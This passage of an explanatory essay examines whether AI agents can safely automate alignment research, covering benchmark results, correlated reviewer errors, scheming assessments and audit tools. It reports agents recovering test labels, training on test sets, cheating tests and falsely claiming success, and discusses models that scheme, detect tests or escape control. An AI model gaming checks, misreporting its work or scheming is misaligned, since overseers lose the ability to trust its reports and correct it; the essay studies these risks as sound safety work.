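Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year of experience in AI safety research, covering seven of the ten behaviours. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven behaviours, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The researchers could only submit a written proposal, which the team then carried out. They never saw a score and could not correct a bad setting or try a second version. If an idea failed the capability check, it counted as zero and the researcher could not fix it. The agents, by contrast, received a score after every attempt and made about 150 attempts per behaviour.

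According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for people. The 85% averages the best methods from several runs, while the 20% averages all six human ideas. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one, according to the same summary. On jailbreaks, Claude's best idea still had a large lead over the best human one, at 67% against 10%.

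Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. A fairer one would let people revise their ideas after seeing the scores, or compare their proposals with the agents' first attempts. The result still helps a laboratory decide how to spend its budget, since an agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the GPUs, and a researcher cost $150.

Starting the agents from a human idea did not help either, as 30 runs that did so performed about as well as 30 that did not. But all of the runs used a survey of published research, so the agents always had some human ideas to work from.

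### What the second design fixed

| Weakness in the first experiment | Change in the second | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agents optimised one score on one task | Several benchmarks, all of which had to improve | All the benchmarks may miss the same thing |
| Agents could recover test labels from their scores | Agents submitted a trained model, not predictions | The best of many noisy scores is still too high |
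| The score included the unfamiliar test cases | Agents never saw the hidden benchmark | The hidden benchmark may share the visible ones' faults |
| Some methods bypassed the problem | Monitors read the code before training | A monitor may not recognise a new trick |

These changes make it much more likely that a high score reflects a real change in the model's behaviour on the benchmarks, but they cannot show that the benchmarks measure the behaviour people care about. As with Amazon's book clusters, new seeds and more test questions would not reveal a mismatch.

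One result suggests that the benchmarks and the behaviour come apart as the scores rise. For two behaviours, Chen and colleagues ran Petri on methods from different parts of the ranking. Lower scores are safer:

| | Untrained model | Near the bottom | Near the middle | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement measured by Petri came between the bottom and the middle of the ranking. The top method for deception did no better than the middle one, and the method near the bottom made the model worse even though its benchmark score had gone up. With only four methods tested for each behaviour, the data cannot show whether progress stops or becomes too slow to detect.

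Petri is also only a substitute for observing the model in real use, and it stops being an independent test once agents optimise for its score. In the study's last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and used Petri to choose the winner. It closed 65% of the gap in 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times as efficient as its production training, but the score covers only the ten behaviours in the study.

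Benchmarks can also miss rare failures. A behaviour that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 has a 2% chance of appearing in a benchmark of 200 conversations. Other failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and the agents have no score to optimise until somebody builds a test for those failures. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements would persist after further training on other tasks.

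### Who should design the benchmarks?

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty in alignment research is shifting from generating and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. Agents can help design evaluations too, but they seem to need detailed guidance. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), an agent using Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 built tests for other research agents. When it worked alone, its benchmark was so easy that Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0.

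| Human guidance | Opus 5 on judging replies to reviewers | Opus 5 on avoiding dead-end ideas |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 83.1 | 90.7 |
| Detailed instructions and selected sources | 65.9 | 84.4 |

Each benchmark had only ten tasks, and the agent working alone chose its own subject, so the 98.0 is not directly comparable with the other scores. A harder benchmark is not necessarily better. Li and colleagues had AI judges check that the tasks were valid, but the judges used the same model as the agent that wrote the tasks. One of those checks did find that a benchmark was easy because its files revealed the answers.

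### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Anthropic developed the agents and ran both alignment studies, and two researchers worked on both. The company benefits if people believe its models can do alignment research, but it has published the code and many unfavourable details, including the failed production trial and the drops in instruction-following. As of early December 2026, no outside team seems to have repeated either study.

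The closest independent evidence is about training models to be more capable. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), agents had ten hours and one GPU to turn a base model into a useful assistant. The best agent scored 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions trained by the base models' own developers. Some agents trained on the test set, and others downloaded a finished model instead of training one.

*Athanor* (2026) reports a better result from October, with more time and a larger budget. Four agents worked for 104 hours, at a cost of about $12,000, on the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that was the student in Anthropic's first experiment. Their version scored 48.2 on a hidden set of tests, and the developer's own assistant scored 47.9. This supports the claim that agents can make progress on a scored training problem. The agents often checked the format of their training data but rarely checked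 whether it was correct. This weakness could matter more in alignment research if the benchmarks don't reveal the mistakes.

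## Delegating alignment research that is hard to score

Suppose a laboratory wants to release a new model, and a research agent reports that the model shows no sign of deception. The agent ran 300 test conversations, and a second model read them and found no lies. The laboratory can count lies in test conversations, but it needs to know whether the model will lie once people rely on it for real work, which no automatic score can measure.

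In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute argue that delegating hard-to-score alignment research to AI agents could lead a laboratory to trust a dangerous model, even if no agent intends harm. An agent might also sabotage the research deliberately, which is a separate problem that needs different safeguards.

### From single studies to an overall verdict

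Many AI companies plan to use each generation of agents to help make the next one safe. Bowkis and colleagues' argument against relying on this plan has five steps:

1. Before releasing the next agent, the laboratory needs an *overall safety assessment*. This is an estimate of the probability that the agent is not *scheming*, meaning that it does not secretly pursue a hidden goal.
2. Producing the estimate involves *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.
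3. Some studies will therefore contain errors that neither the agents nor the human reviewers notice.
4. Even if every study is sound, the studies may all be uncertain for the same reason. Anyone who treats them as independent will be too confident in the total.
5. The laboratory releases an unsafe agent in the belief that it is safe, and may then use that agent to assess its successor.

Some tasks are hard to define precisely but easy to supervise. For example, people can tell when a picture shows a bus, even if they can't say exactly what makes it so. It is much harder to decide what 300 conversations reveal about a model that will work on its own for weeks. An agent can get this wrong even if its code and statistics are perfect.

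People make such mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance, the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues worry that alignment researchers may not get the same chance to correct a mistake, because the experiment that reveals it could be the release of a dangerous system.

### Why agents could make it worse

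Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in agents' research may be harder to find than errors in human research:

- Developers train agents on human approval, which removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- Agents make mistakes that people would not expect. An agent might name a file `scheming_test.py`, for example, and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.
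- Copies of one model share their weights and training data, so they tend to make the same mistakes.
- Agents produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and the connections between studies become hard to follow.
- Future agents may use arguments that no person can understand.

The last reason is speculation about systems that don't exist yet. There is better evidence that current models present bad work as good. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.5 falsely reported success on such tasks 29% of the time. But the companies caught these attempts, so the figures are weak evidence of how many errors get past a reviewer.

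The argument also assumes that people give agents' research nearly as much weight as their own. A laboratory that knows the research contains hidden errors may trust it less. A thousand new papers would then change the laboratory's opinion only a little, so producing them would waste money but wouldn't make anyone overconfident.

### What five agreeing reviewers are worth

Suppose five reviewers read the agent's report on deception, and each judges such reports correctly 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that the majority is right is

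0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² ≈ 0.94

The three terms are the chances that exactly five, four or three reviewers are right. If the reviewers always err together, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single reviewer.

Most groups fall somewhere in between. In a simple model, all five reviewers make the same judgement with probability *ρ* and judge independently the rest of the time. The correlation between any two reviewers' errors is then also *ρ*. A common estimate of how many independent reviewers *k* correlated ones are worth is

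*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

| Correlation *ρ* | Worth this many independent reviewers | Majority is right | A unanimous verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 94% | 0.1% |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 91% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 87% | 15% |
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 20% |

As reviewers' errors become more correlated, the majority's accuracy falls slowly, but unanimous verdicts become unreliable even at a moderate correlation. This matters because a laboratory is likely to feel safest when all its reviewers agree.

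*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges that had to pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, even though the models come from different companies, so the three together were worth about 1.4 independent judges.

A panel of six leading models was equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five weaker models doubled that to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for three strong models alone. Choosing reviewers only for their independence can therefore lower accuracy.

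In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested how well nine models judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

Kohli counted the most common answer among 100 people as correct, but people often disagreed about these sentences, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. Neither study used research reports, where the correlation could be higher or lower.

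### Ten studies with one assumption

The same problem affects studies. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each find no sign of scheming but all rely on the same theory of how language models behave.

To see how much this could matter, suppose the laboratory begins with a 20% suspicion that its model is deceptive. Each of ten studies would miss deception half the time, and none ever gives a false alarm. If the studies are independent and all ten find nothing, the probability that the model is deceptive falls to

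0.2 × 0.5¹⁰ / (0.2 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.8) ≈ 0.0002

or 0.02%. Now suppose all ten studies assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. If the model is deceptive, there is a 10% chance that this assumption is false and that every study misses the deception for that reason. Each study on its own still misses deception half the time, but the probability after ten clean results is about

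0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.024

or 2.4%, which is 100 times as high. Another 90 studies with the same assumption would leave it at 2.4%, while one good study without the assumption could lower it a lot.

Researchers can diagram which findings depend on which assumptions and calculate the total from the diagram. Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian belief networks, a standard method for this. But a diagram includes only the dependencies that somebody has noticed.

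### Training agents for work that nobody can grade

More human feedback would not solve the problem, because it contains the same mistakes the reviewers make. Bowkis and colleagues consider two main alternatives.

One approach is *generalisation*, where developers train an agent on a related task they can grade and hope the skill carries over. For example, they could train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then ask it to design better ones. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent will learn to predict bad measurements. Developers would also still have to grade the harder task to find out whether the skill carried over.

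The other approach, *scalable oversight*, uses AI to help people judge difficult work. An agent might split a question into smaller ones, or two agents might debate until they find the single point that decides it. This helps if the smaller questions are easier, but some will still need judgement. For the report on deception, someone might still have to judge how much an experiment on a small model deliberately made deceptive reveals about a large ordinary one. Existing methods also have no good way to combine answers that are uncertain for the same reason.

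Bowkis and colleagues also suggest *compactification*, in which an agent condenses a large body of research into a few new studies. The score would be how well a second agent can predict the conclusions of the original research from the new studies alone. People would have less to check and fewer connections to follow. However, if the original studies share a mistake, a good compactification will preserve it.

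These are proposals, and Bowkis and colleagues describe the problems with both main approaches as unsolved.

### Using experiments to make progress on the rest

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is more hopeful. Carlsmith's goal is an agent that does alignment research safely and as well as the best human experts. People would not have to judge superhuman research to build it, and it could then help with more capable systems. He divides research by how people judge it:

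| Kind of research | How people judge it | An example about deception |
|---|---|---|
| Raising a number | They look at the number | Train a model to score better on a deception benchmark |
| Empirical research | They run experiments and test predictions | Find out which kinds of training make a model deceptive |
| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it | Decide whether results on today's models apply to much more capable ones |

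Carlsmith thinks most empirical alignment research resembles ordinary science, which people have judged fairly well in physics and biology. Companies also want AI to do research in those fields, so they have a commercial reason to get better at checking its work, although their methods may come too late to help with alignment. He is less confident about conceptual research because people have a poor record of settling questions in philosophy or politics by argument alone.

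His main proposal is to automate empirical research first and use it to improve methods for judging conceptual research. Agents could run many experiments on whether debate helps people find mistakes. They could also study when an agent that is careful on checkable questions stays careful on uncheckable ones, and improve tools for examining what happens inside a model. A laboratory could then have reasons to trust the agent that wrote a conceptual argument, even if nobody could fully check the argument.

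For the report on deception, this approach should work well on some questions, such as whether the model lies in the 300 conversations and whether that result holds for new ones. It is less clear whether the approach can establish what the model would do if it had far more power.

Although their conclusions differ, Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that combining experiments into a safety assessment is partly conceptual work. He thinks people could do most of that work for a human-level research agent. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that the agents' experiments already involve many small judgements, such as which behaviours to look for and how to read a conversation, and that these affect the assessment no matter who writes it.

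Evidence from agents' empirical work partly supports both sides. Agents have chosen unrepresentative data and misread their own controls, but human experts found these mistakes by examining the work. So ordinary scientific checking can catch such mistakes if people do enough of it.

The same division explains why Anthropic calls its scored alignment studies comparatively safe to automate. A benchmark shows whether each method works, so the result doesn't depend on a fallible reviewer, but someone still has to judge whether the benchmark measures the right thing.

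### Results that are unsafe to check directly

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the AI Security Institute's alignment team, argues that alignment research could be harder to automate than research on making models more capable because alignment is harder to test safely. Engineers can test whether a bridge design will carry a lorry by building the bridge and driving a lorry over it, but the equivalent test for a very capable model would be to give it real power and see whether it abuses that power.

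The note describes a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but may kill them. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe, but may not predict what happens in patients. AI developers have useful options in between, such as testing a trading agent with imaginary money, then with real money, and learning from the losses. In alignment, the most direct test could be a catastrophe, and the safe tests may not measure what matters.

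Cold Takes' *AI safety seems hard to measure* compares the problem to that of King Lear, who had to decide how much power to give each daughter before learning how she would use it. Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls the problem "generalization without room for mistakes" and treats it as the most fundamental one in giving AI systems safe motives.

There are several replies:

- *Progress is gradual.* A commenter on the note points out that each model has been only somewhat more capable than the last, so results on one should mostly apply to the next. This helps if behaviour also changes gradually. But a model's first real opportunity to escape human control might come suddenly.
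- *People face the same problem.* Another point from the same comment is that human researchers also struggle to do alignment research without a measurable goal. That is true, but it only weakens the claim that agents are worse, not the claim that the work is dangerous to get wrong.
- *Test the tools instead.* *Testbed evals* proposes asking how well the safety methods work on many similar but harmless cases, rather than how safe one particular system is. For deception, researchers could train small models to deceive and count how many a method catches.
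- *Other dangerous technologies managed it.* Carlsmith asks how much untestable theory engineers needed to build rockets and nuclear reactors. They learned most of what they needed from experiments and mathematics.

Testing the tools is the most useful reply for the report on deception, because the laboratory can do it before release. The laboratory still has to assume that the deception it plants resembles real deception. One objection to the comparison with rockets is that engineers could lose a rocket and try again. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research* similarly argues that AI developers can recover from a failed attempt to make a model more capable, but perhaps not from an alignment failure.

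### How the report could be wrong

An ordinary bug in machine learning often lowers the score, and the researcher looks for the cause. In a search for deception, a broken test finds nothing, which is what everybody hoped for. These mistakes could all produce the report:

| Mistake | Why the model looks honest | Evidence that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few conversations | A model that lies in 1 conversation in 1,000 has a 74% chance of telling no lie in 300 | The highest rate of lying that fits the data, here about 1% |
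| The model recognises the test | It behaves well because of a clue such as a file name | The same tasks with neutral names and realistic details |
| The judge overlooks lies | It doesn't know the relevant facts | Conversations with known lies, mixed in with the others |
| Failed runs count as honest | An empty answer contains no lies | A count of complete answers, and some transcripts that a person has read |
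| The script loads the wrong model | The agent tested an older, honest version | The model's name and version in the log |
| Developers trained the model against the same detector | It learned to avoid the detector | A different detector that nobody used in training |
| The agent ran several tests and reported the cleanest | The others may have found something | A log of every test and a plan from before the first one |

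*How might we safely pass the buck to AI* suggests using a second detection tool to check whether training against the first removed the behaviour. If the model only learned to fool the first tool, the second may reveal it.

A good check on the whole procedure is to run it on a model known to be deceptive. If the agent reports no sign of deception in that model either, its report on the new model is very weak evidence.

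*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for this kind of test, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring a country or deferring to users, and not to admit it. An investigating agent using Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat, and in 58% with the best extra tool, which generates many varied openings for the model to continue.

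If an audit missed deception as often as these runs missed the hidden behaviour, and never raised a false alarm, one clean result would lower the estimated probability of deception from 20% to only about 14% with ordinary chat, or to just under 10% with the best tool.

Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger investigator would probably do better. But the agent could be wrong nine times out of ten, and it knew that each model was hiding something. An agent that audits a new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

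The results also show why adding a second method can be more useful than repeating the first. Using ordinary chat alone, the agent found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found deference to users in only 17. When it also had summaries of conversations from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, it found the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the deference in 41. A laboratory that only repeated the ordinary chat would keep missing many of the same behaviors.

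Some of the extra tools produced useful evidence that the agent ignored or misunderstood. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. A laboratory should therefore test the agent and its tools together, even if each tool works well on its own.

### Testing agents before relying on them

Bowkis and colleagues propose testing agents on hard research problems whose answers the examiner already knows. Some of these problems could come from research that people finished after the agent's training cutoff. The examiner would give the agent the project's notes, code and meeting records up to some point, let it continue the work, and compare its conclusions with what the researchers eventually found. Other problems could be questions that an expert can answer but a non-expert can't. A non-expert would supervise the agent using debate or some other method, and the expert would then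 grade the result.

They also suggest testing whether agents can forecast groups of connected events, which requires the same skill as combining connected studies. In another test, one team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team would look for them with the help of agents, to show which kinds of error people miss.

A laboratory would need many problems with known answers, because an agent that makes no serious mistake on 30 of them could still have a true error rate of almost 10%. These problems may also be easier to judge than the ones that matter most, since people have already solved them.

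As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a full test of this kind, but researchers have tested some of the skills involved. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, and 19 models then predicted which of two proposals a researcher preferred.

Claude Fable 5 did best, at 60%, and the others were indistinguishable from guessing. Other researchers agreed with the preferences 77% of the time. The test covers only 92 pairs and predates the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

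Before the researchers discussed the proposals, they agreed with one another 53% of the time, which is hardly better than chance. Discussion alone did not help, but agreement rose to 68% for the judgements that researchers felt strongly confident about afterwards. Baig and colleagues reached 77% by also keeping only pairs with a clear difference in score. The low initial agreement fits Bowkis and colleagues' description of a fuzzy task. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked, so a model could match the researchers' preferences and still choose bad projects.

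For conceptual research, *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for a right answer by grading arguments instead of conclusions. People can often agree that a particular objection to a moral theory fails, even if they never agree on whether the theory is true. The dataset contains 951 objections with expert ratings.

One example is an argument meant to derive a moral duty from facts alone. It starts from the premise that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The objection is that this premise already contains an "ought". The experts rated the objection's strength between 0 and 0.1 out of 1, because the premise only reports what someone believes, but Claude Opus 4 rated it 0.9.

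That model is now old, and more capable models generally scored better on the dataset. But a high score could be misleading. The long objections that the experts wrote themselves were almost always strong, so a model could score well by learning to recognise their style. One person also supplied most of the ratings.

A laboratory can trust agents with some tasks while people keep control of others. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) discusses this approach and recommends giving full responsibility only to agents slightly more capable than the work requires, since weaker agents are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme. For the report on deception, the laboratory could let agents write the tests and run them on models with known behaviours, while people decide which assumptions the studies share and whether the evidence justifies a release.
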